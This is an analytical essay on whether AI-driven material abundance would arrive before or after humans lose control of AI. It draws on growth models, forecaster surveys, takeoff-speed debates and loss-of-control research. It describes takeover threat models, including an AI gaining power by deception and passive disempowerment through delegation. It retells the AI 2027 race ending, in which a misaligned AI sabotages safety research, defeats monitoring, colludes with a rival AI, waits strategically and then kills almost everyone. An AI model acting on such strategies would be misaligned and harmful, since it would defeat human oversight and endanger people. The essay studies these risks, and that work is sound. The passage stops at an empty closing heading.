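# Will AI bring material abundance before or after humans lose control of it?

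## What abundance and loss of control mean, and the orders in which they could come

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make ordinary people far richer, and it might escape human control. Both could happen to the same society, and researchers disagree about which would come first. The order could affect how much regulation voters want, how much money governments have, and what workers and citizens can still insist on.

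Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task, see little question of whether abundance or loss of control would come first. They think the outcome depends entirely on whether developers can give such systems the goals they intend. They expect humanity to lose power for good if developers fail, and the AI to solve the remaining problems if they succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against this all-or-nothing view. It describes a possible future in which everyone has "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy", and treats AI takeover as one danger among several, alongside new weapons and power grabs by whoever controls the AI. Some of those dangers would arrive before any trustworthy superintelligence existed to help with them,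 so a society would have to face them with whatever money and institutions it had at the time.

### What counts as abundance

People use the word abundance to mean that an economy produces more, that households consume more, or that necessities such as housing, food and medical care become cheap enough for everyone to have them. These often happen together but don't have to, and Ireland is a good example of a country where they haven't.

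Ireland's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of what the country produces in a year divided by its population, was 138% above the EU average in 2025, according to the Eurostat figures in the Bulgarian National Statistical Institute's *Actual individual consumption per capita in the EU*. But the Irish consume roughly as much as other Europeans do. Their actual individual consumption, which covers all the goods and services that households use, whether the household, the government or a charity pays for them, was level with the EU average in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus household consumption near EU average in 2024* (2025).

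Much of the difference leaves the country. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (2026) puts GDP in 2025 at €602 billion, of which a net €173 billion went abroad, largely as profits of foreign-owned companies. After further corrections, mostly for intellectual property and leased aircraft recorded in Irish accounts, the office puts "modified" national income at €334 billion, or 55% of GDP. High output has not made Irish homes cheap either. Housing costs were 190% of the EU average in 2025, the highest in the union, according to the Bulgarian institute's *Household consumption*. That figure isn't adjusted for Irish wages, so we can't tell from it alone who can afford a home.

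AI did not cause any of this, but an AI boom could follow the same pattern, with a country hosting the data centres and booking the profits while its residents notice little change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy looks rich in the statistics.

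Abundance therefore means a large and lasting rise in what ordinary people can consume, rather than a rise in output. A one-off government cheque doesn't count because it doesn't last, and a stock-market boom doesn't count if most of the gains go to a few large shareholders.

### What counts as losing control

Humans have lost control when they can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that make the important decisions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions of loss of control in use and found no agreement, even on whether lost control could be regained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that it could, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss with no clear way to regain control.

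Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A society could lose control in the sense defined above while everyone in it stayed alive and well fed. The scale has no obvious place for that case, because Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain for their method.

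Humans could lose control of AI by two broad routes. One is an AI takeover, in which AI systems come to hold decisive power by force, by deception or because people delegated it to them. The version that gets the most attention is sudden and usually involves misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal does better with more money, computing power and influence, so it has a reason to acquire them. If such systems are more capable than people, and companies and armies have already deployed them widely, they may succeed.

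Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI. It requires no plot, and each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it. For example, a bank might hand its lending decisions to AI, and then a ministry might hand over its drafting. The definition doesn't include the claim that competition would push everyone to do this, which is a separate argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between "active" and "passive" loss of control. It is active when AI systems work around or oppose human oversight, and passive when people delegate important decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. The two can overlap, because a system that people have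 already trusted with everything has little control left to take.

A seizure of power by humans differs from both routes. A small group with obedient AI could rule everyone else, leaving most people without a say, but some humans could still switch the machines off.

Whether people could be rich and powerless at once depends on what sort of power they lose. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation destroys people's ability to build a decent life, including to get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity without influence over the direction of civilisation. Incapacitation rules out abundance more or less by definition, but disenfranchised people could still have large houses and excellent medicine.

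### Four dates

"Which comes first?" sounds like a question about two events. It is safer to keep four dates apart:

- the date when AI with the necessary capability exists;
- the point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent loss of control, even if nothing looks wrong yet;
- the date when ordinary people become much richer;
- the date when loss of control becomes visible.

The point of no return is the least familiar of these. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that it is the date worth forecasting, and that it could fall years before any AI holds political power. In one example, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy, their abilities improve faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and the profits create so much political opposition to slowing the process down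 that nobody can do it. By then it is too late to prevent a takeover, even though no AI has rebelled.

Kokotajlo concedes that influence might decline over years rather than disappear in a day, in which case the "point" is a convenient simplification. People may also be unable to identify its date until long afterwards, if ever.

In a companion essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo explains why the dates can drift apart. Faster growth needs certain AI capabilities and then some time for them to take effect. So does a point of no return, but the capabilities may be different ones and the delay may be shorter. The same reasoning works for abundance as defined here:

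date of abundance = date of the capabilities that enrich people + delay before people feel it

point of no return = date of the capabilities that threaten control + delay before it is too late

If the second sum gives the earlier date, loss of control comes first in the sense that matters for prevention. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. One reason to doubt that they will is that an AI that takes a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for it as a strategist. Another is that changing an economy involves factories, products and established competitors, while winning a political struggle may not.

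Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth picked up only around 1850. This precedent shows only that decisive power can change hands before growth accelerates, and Kokotajlo admits that other precedents may support a different conclusion.

People could grow richer only long after AI becomes able to do most knowledge work. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. It gives a 50% chance that this gap is under ten years. This is one writer's judgement, and it concerns jobs rather than household consumption, which might rise later still.

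Suppose AI can do most office work in year 1. The point of no return has passed by year 4, because the banks, the ministries and the army rely on AI systems they could not replace, and the firms that profit from those systems can block any attempt to replace them. AI spreads slowly through the rest of the economy, and household consumption doubles only in year 11. In year 15 a government orders the systems shut down and discovers that it can't enforce the order. Anyone who lived through this would remember abundance coming four years before the trouble, but the chance to keep control had passed seven years before abundance.

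Prosperity could help hide the problem. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a period in which people keep their wealth, and may even grow wealthier, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Growth figures would look excellent throughout this period. Stix and colleagues describe a related "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They expect economic and strategic incentives to push societies into this state. A vulnerable society may still be able to withdraw the systems' permissions or hold off the danger with monitoring and emergency plans, so it has not necessarily passed the point of no return, but it might be hard to tell from the outside whether it has.

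So the question of which came first depends on the date of enrichment and the point of no return. The visible date matters for politics, since people react to what they see, or think they see. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of very advanced AI alone could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. Alarm could therefore come before any of the four dates.

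### Four terms from economics

The effects of the order run through income, taxes and leverage, and four terms come up constantly.

**Labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. If a bakery has €1,000 left each day after paying for flour and electricity, and spends €600 of it on wages, its labour share is 60%. Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at about 60% too. The percentage depends heavily on which measure of national income is used. In Central Statistics Office figures for 2025, employees' pay in Ireland was 27% of GDP but 49% of modified national income.

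**Fiscal capacity** is a government's ability to raise revenue and spend it on what it chooses. A town council with a working property tax can hire a school nurse, but one funded only by grants earmarked for roads cannot, however large the grants.

**Bargaining power** is what a party can obtain because others would lose if it withheld its cooperation. The only plumber in a village has a lot of it when the pipes freeze, but much less once a second plumber moves in.

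A **windfall** is income that reaches a government or owner without a matching effort by the population. A family that rents out an inherited flat receives one. For governments, the classic example is oil revenue. It is an open question how closely taxes on AI companies would resemble oil revenue.

### Three orders

Abundance comes first if people become much richer while they can still prevent loss of control. Loss of control comes first if the point of no return passes before people become much richer. The two come together if the dates fall close together, for instance because handing decisions to AI produces both the growth and the dependence. The table lists questions to test, and in most cells the answer could go either way.

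| Order | Regulation? | Government revenue? | Bargaining power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance first | Would comfortable voters demand more safety, or protect the source of their comfort? | Would new revenue pay for oversight, or make governments depend on AI firms? | Would savings let people hold out for better terms after their work has lost value? |
| Loss of control first | Would voters back strict rules before they had seen any large benefit? | Could governments pay for safeguards out of today's taxes? | Would people use their leverage while others still needed their work? |
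| Both together | Could regulators restrain the systems that were raising everyone's income? | Would the money arrive in time to be of any use? | Would leverage disappear just as there was more to bargain over? |

Either event may never happen. Abundance might not arrive if the gains stay with a few owners, or if the public stops the technology from spreading. Some prominent people doubt that humans will lose control of AI. Bales quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Bales also notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, take the threat seriously. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

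Experiments have not settled the matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits that could help an AI escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality of the evidence, most of which came from artificial settings, not the probability that an AI will escape control. Better evidence may be hard to get, since no responsible laboratory would release a dangerous system to see what it did. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the assessment did not cover passive loss of control.

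Organised resistance might also slow, split or reverse the course of AI, according to Jedlička, who objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show people sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to sway governments and public opinion. Jedlička's historical cases make resistance plausible but don't show that it would succeed. If it did, it might prevent both the loss of control and the abundance.

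## How soon AI could make people much richer

If incomes grow by 2% a year, roughly the recent American pace, they rise by about a third in 15 years. At 4.7% they double in that time, and at 16.6% they multiply by ten. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, use this arithmetic to argue that people should first estimate how rich a country will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate that implies. A rate of 4.7% sounds low beside forecasts common in the AI industry. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has suggested 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who mentions 30% or more. But an economy growing by 16.6% a year would be a hundred times its present size after 30 years.

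If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it has to exceed 6% for the next ten to double incomes by the same date. These figures all measure output, which can rise a lot without ordinary people consuming much more, as it has in Ireland.

### Why replacing workers with machines could speed up growth

In the Solow model, the standard textbook account of growth, an economy produces goods with labour and capital (machines, buildings and computers). People save part of what they produce and spend it on more capital. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are no extra workers to use it. If workers receive 60% of income, doubling capital raises output by only about 32%, but it doubles the cost of replacing what wears out. Eventually all the saving goes on replacements, and growth stops unless technology improves.

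Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Each new machine brings its own labour with it, so doubling the machines doubles output, at least until land or energy runs short. Growth then follows a simple rule:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

If a country invests 25% of its output, gets 30 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.05, or 2.5% a year. If each dollar of capital produced a dollar a year, growth would be 20%. So although full automation removes the limit on growth, growth is fast only if the machines are cheap and productive. If AI also improves the machines every year, growth speeds up.

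Restrepo (2025) models the long run, once computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, output grows with the supply of computing power, and workers' share of income tends towards zero. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. People could still earn more than they do today, because a tiny share of a much larger economy can be a lot of money.

Until machines can do everything, the work they can't do holds back the rest. How much it does so depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When it is close to zero, tasks are like the ingredients of a cake, and extra flour doesn't help a baker who has no eggs. Suppose AI supplies half of the economy's inputs free and without limit, while the other half stays exactly as it was. In the usual version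 of the model, with an elasticity σ below 1, this multiplies output by

2^(σ / (1 − σ))

Output doubles if the elasticity (σ) is 0.5, but gets only a one-time rise of 19% if it is 0.2. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports the same 19% from an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, and predicts that changes of this size will take a few decades. The research group Epoch AI is more optimistic. Its model uses a setting equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6, at which output would nearly triple. In that model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

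These calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle, and the gains are larger if they move into the remaining jobs. Even so, much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over the value of one number, which economists have had to estimate from earlier kinds of work and earlier machines.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets the elasticity at 0.5, while noting that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company Amodei runs. It assigns no probabilities to its scenarios and describes them as a way to see what different beliefs about AI imply for the American economy.

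For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues choose what share of all tasks AI could affect by 2030 and how widely people would use it for those tasks. Multiplying the two gives the share of work done with AI. They put these at 14% and 10% in mid-2026, which makes 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, the two figures reach 50% and 60%, which makes 30% of all work, or roughly half of what office and professional workers do. They also choose how much AI raises productivity on those tasks, how often it works without a person, how many new tasks appear for people to do, and how hard it is for displaced office workers to find other jobs.

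| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than double |
| Share of AI use that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
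| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is only 32% higher than it would have been if AI had never arrived and the economy had kept growing by 2% a year. It is 40% higher than in mid-2026, which would be astonishing growth for three and a half years but well short of a doubling.

The 15.4% is the growth rate over the final twelve months. It is a logarithmic change, equal to about 16.6% in ordinary percentages, and an economy growing at that rate would be ten times larger in 15 years. The model stops at 2030, largely because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robots, so it doesn't cover whether growth could continue at that pace.

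In the extreme scenario, workers as a group would gain almost nothing by then. The labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so total pay is about what it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital get the entire increase. Pay in office and professional jobs is slightly lower than in mid-2026, and 17.9% of those workers are unemployed. Builders, electricians and others whose work AI doesn't affect directly earn 34% more than they would have without it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the office workers' losses, but they know of no precedent for a transfer that large in response to new technology. Without such a transfer, or some other way of spreading the income from capital, most people would not yet have abundance despite the boom.

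The extreme scenario also needs much more capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that without AI the capital stock would be worth 3.5 years of output. In the extreme scenario it is 56% larger, and the extra capital is worth about two years of output, nearly all of it built after mid-2026. For comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in AI data centres and their equipment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be bigger than the railway boom relative to the economy, but the eight-year total is less than a third of one year's output.

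Korinek and colleagues do not model how people decide to save, and they acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They argue that this is reasonable because data centres can draw on a world market for finance and take only a year or two to build. Americans would have to consume less in the meantime if they saved the money themselves, and some of the profits would go abroad if foreigners supplied it. When Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is much harder to obtain, the GDP gain in their extreme scenario shrinks from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ends up 9% below the no-AI path instead of 10% above it.

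On the other hand, the model may understate how much AI helps research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of useful ideas by 2030, because laboratories still have to wait for experiments and other physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out some ways research and automation could speed each other up, and say their estimate for innovation is probably a lower bound.

### What double-digit growth would require

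Moll and Imas do not doubt that AI will become extremely capable. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They also accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out growth above 10%. But they consider such rates extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, because double-digit growth would need five things to be true at once:

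- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. If AI makes tax returns free, people spend the money they save on something else, such as childcare, restaurant meals or a house by the sea. AI may not be able to supply much more of those. Meanwhile, tax returns become such a small part of the economy that tripling their number hardly affects GDP. According to Moll and Imas, messy jobs that are hard to automate, services people want from another person, and scarce physical inputs could all hold growth back in this way.

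The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out one way the condition about customers could fail. Unemployed office workers would presumably spend less, which could put other people out of work too. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce this feedback, so it may be too optimistic about how smoothly the economy would adjust to a shock of that size.

Double-digit growth may not need all five conditions. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any contribution from automated research, because AI spreads so quickly through existing office work. That growth would run out once AI had taken over the office work, unless robots or better technology followed. The five conditions are more convincing as requirements for keeping growth above 10% for a decade.

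Economic statistics may also miss some of what people gain from AI, as Moll and Imas acknowledge. If free medical advice from an AI replaces a visit to a doctor, the patient may be better off while GDP falls. People could therefore become richer somewhat sooner than one would expect from the growth figures.

They have bet money that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached 12%, which is far more than they expect. They would lose if growth matched the extreme scenario's final pace in any of those years.

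### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, slightly above the official and private forecasts of about 2%. Yet most respondents expected AI to advance considerably by 2030. On average, the economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%.

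Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even then, the median economist predicted GDP growth of 3.5%, and the experts as a whole predicted about 4%. The table shows how long GDP would take to double if each rate lasted.

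| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent, Karger and colleagues | 2.5% | 28 |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 20 |
| All experts, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% | 18 |
| Baseline of Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 14 to 18 |
| Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, final year | 15.4% | between 4 and 5 |

The research organisation RAND's estimate is somewhere in the middle. Its simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could add 3.8 percentage points to growth.

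Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. Evidence that AI is improving may therefore not bring their forecasts closer together. For example, two economists could see AI outperform every paralegal in the country and still disagree about whether to expect economic growth of 3% or 10%.

The economists gave sensible reasons for caution, such as the slow adoption of earlier technologies, ageing populations and shortages of infrastructure. But no earlier technology could do most of what people do, and the historical record may be a poor guide to one that can. The economists seem to have known this, since their answers were much more uncertain for rapid progress than for the future they expected. They also answered before most of the AI advances of 2026. Those advances make the rapid scenario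 more likely, but they don't show whether 4% is the right growth rate for it.

### When AI agents can work together

To understand why the economy has changed so little, we may need to look at organisations rather than individual AI agents. Companies compete as organisations, and an organisation is more than a collection of skilled individuals. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) make this argument in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work.

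Imas and colleagues distinguish competence (skill at single tasks such as coding or mathematics) from coordination (the ability of agents to work together). A company could replace its engineers with a thousand excellent AI programmers, but if they duplicated one another's work and broke one another's code, the thousandth would add nothing and the company would still need people to organise everything. Human firms have the same difficulty. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm stops growing when organising one more activity inside it costs more than buying it from outside.

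AI could exceed that limit. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model in which coordination determines how a firm's productivity changes as its workforce grows. If AI agents coordinate well enough, all-AI firms can outcompete their rivals. In a summary of the essay, Imas writes that the effects will probably appear in wages before employment or market structure, and that most tests of AI do not yet measure coordination.

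If this theory is right, growth could stay ordinary for years while agents get better at single tasks, then pick up quickly once they can run large organisations. We can't use the theory to predict when abundance will arrive, but it weakens the case for simply extending past growth trends. It also matters for control, because thousands of agents that work well together without people would be more productive but probably harder to supervise.

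### What the economy has done so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. That is already within the range Moll and Imas consider reasonable for the coming years, but it is one quarter's growth scaled up to a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour, which matters more for lasting prosperity, was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

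Most of AI's economic effect so far has come from building data centres and from rising share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the data centres. Including the stock-market boom, which encourages people to spend more, raises the estimate to about 0.6%. These are cumulative effects since mid-2024, not additions to growth every year.

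The data-centre effect is small because Americans import most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and computers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Furman expects the effect to reach about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if spending levels off, or 0.7% if it keeps growing. If the boom ended and the stock-market gains disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

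This estimate leaves out AI's effect on productivity, which is what would make people richer in the long run. Furman thinks a small gain is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

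None of this is strong evidence against the extreme scenario, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same place in mid-2026 and barely diverge until after 2027. Before about 2028, no one could tell from GDP alone which scenario was under way.

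## Whether AI is used on AI research before the rest of the economy

Growth figures may also be a poor guide to how close people are to losing control. AI companies could use their best systems first to design better AI, which could become very powerful while the rest of the economy had hardly changed. Or AI could spread through offices and factories first, making people richer, or at least putting many of them out of work, while it was still weak enough to control. Researchers have argued about this for years, and in 2026 AI companies published relevant figures.

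### Christiano's doublings and Kokotajlo's objection

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

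Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself. He thought somebody would have AI that could grow the economy by, say, 50% in a year before anyone had AI that could double it, probably years earlier rather than months. Companies would pay a great deal for the weaker AI, and armies would gain nearly as much from it as from the stronger one. By the time anyone built superintelligence, the world would already be much richer, and people would have some experience with AI that was almost as capable.

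The name is confusing, because AI changes the economy sooner in a slow takeoff of this kind. The change could also look abrupt in the growth figures. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which AI can replace people at everything and its output triples every year. The table shows this case, assuming that people's output grows by 2% a year.

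| Year | Growth over the past year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 101% | 75% |

This economy passes Christiano's test because its output slightly more than doubles between year 0 and year 4. But growth in year 1 is only 5%, which a government might attribute to a good year, and four years later output doubles in one year.

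In 2020 Kokotajlo objected that the point of no return could pass before growth picked up. This could happen most directly if AI systems won a political struggle or a war. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and Kokotajlo suspects that politics can move even faster than war.

An AI that could neutralise its opponents would not have to go that far, because it would have all the time it needed. Kokotajlo described the opposition in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos that likes to write blog posts". If the method meant to make an AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to support the respected people who already believed the method had worked.

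People could also bring about the point of no return using AI that has no goals of its own. A company that dismissed the dangers could use its AI to persuade others to dismiss them too. Persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that people couldn't agree on safety rules. In a cold war, governments might keep the best AI for themselves, and economic growth would stay ordinary because businesses couldn't buy it.

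Kokotajlo also describes how AI tools might speed up research so much that several better generations exist before the first useful one has spread widely enough to raise economic growth. One of those later generations might be able to take control quickly.

Some of the routes look less likely now than they did in 2020. The opposition is no longer tiny. Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their systems secure. Companies also haven't hoarded AI enough to keep it out of the economy. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs. The route through research looks more likely than it did, for the reasons below.

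Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI should raise growth at least somewhat before it becomes dangerous, because there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power. He replies that AI has to automate an unusually large share of human tasks before growth visibly speeds up. If that share is 30%, AI may by then have learned enough to seize power in at least one way.

This reply doesn't quite establish Kokotajlo's conclusion. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario also has AI involved in 30% of all work, with the economy growing by about 15% a year at that point. So the reply makes it plausible that the two kinds of capability arrive together. The case for losing control first then depends on how long each takes to have an effect.

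Kokotajlo's main historical evidence is the European conquests. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between European dominance of the oceans and faster growth would take between 18 months and 15 years.

But some conquests came after economic growth. European states divided up most of Africa only after 1880, when they had steamships, railways and machine guns. The ships and cannon that helped Europeans conquer the Americas were of little use on a farm or in a workshop, whereas a single AI system might be able to plan a coup and also do a company's accounts. That makes AI more likely to start enriching people at about the time it becomes dangerous.

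### When the later capability acts first

Since each event's date is a capability date plus a lag, subtracting one from the other shows what decides the order:

point of no return − date of fast growth = (takeover capability date − growth capability date) + (takeover lag − growth lag)

If the result is negative, people lose control first.

Suppose AI that could make the economy grow very fast exists in 2029, but firms need six years to build the factories and reorganise their work around it, so fast growth starts in 2035. AI that could take over doesn't exist until 2031, but it needs only one year to reach a position from which people can't remove it, so the point of no return comes in 2032. The formula gives (2031 − 2029) + (1 − 6) = −3, which means people lose control three years before fast growth starts, even though the AI that could take over was developed two years after the AI that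 could speed up growth.

Fast growth would come first only if the takeover capability appeared after 2034, or if firms adopted AI much faster. If firms took two years to adopt AI instead of six, fast growth would begin in 2031, a year before the point of no return.

Using AI for AI research shortens the time between one AI capability and the next. If two capabilities are five years of ordinary research apart, and AI makes research five times faster, they arrive one year apart. Whether abundance or loss of control comes first then depends almost entirely on the lag between each capability and its effects.

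Faster AI research does little to speed up getting planning permission, building power stations or retraining staff, so the growth lag could stay long. Very capable AI might shorten it by designing factories and managing their construction. Even then, abundance would come later, because the additional output would take time to reach households.

The takeover lag is harder to estimate, since nobody has observed one. It could be much longer than a year if an AI had to wait for robots that could run power stations and chip factories without people.

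### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with Kokotajlo as its lead author, describes in detail a bad case in which AI research gets the best AI before the rest of the economy does. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its best AI on its own research. By March 2027 it has AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and more cheaply. By June, AI is helping OpenBrain make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every month, though overall progress is only about five times faster than usual because the company can't get computers any more quickly. The public gets a weaker version of the programming AI in July.

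In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a misaligned system that is better at AI research than any human. An older AI finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about this to the press, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

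AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

| Date | Control | Prosperity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control | GDP is already growing very fast |
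| 2028 | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and the system for monitoring it no longer works | A boom raises tax revenue, people lose their jobs but get generous support, and factories make a million robots a month by December |
| 2029 | American and Chinese AI systems agree on a joint successor that serves their goals instead of people's | People live on a luxurious basic income, and poverty ends |
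| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | |

In the story, growth has already accelerated when people lose their last real chance to keep control of AI, but ordinary people become rich only afterwards, in 2028 and 2029. Anyone living in 2029 would think that abundance had come first and that the predicted disaster had not happened. People trust the AI more with every week that passes without a betrayal, and some of the safety researchers who had warned about it say they were wrong.

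In the AI 2027 scenario, a misaligned AI delays its attack on people because waiting makes success more certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that the AI could attack as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. The AI therefore has its own reasons to build the economy that makes people rich.

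All this is a story, and it doesn't independently support Kokotajlo's argument, because he made the argument first and then led the writing of a scenario that follows it. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that working through a specific hypothesis can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true.

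One advantage of a detailed story is that people can compare it with events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some predictions had failed. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and a survey showed less public attention to AI than predicted. These comparisons cover only the early part of the story, before prosperity and human control diverge.

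### The case for ordinary work first

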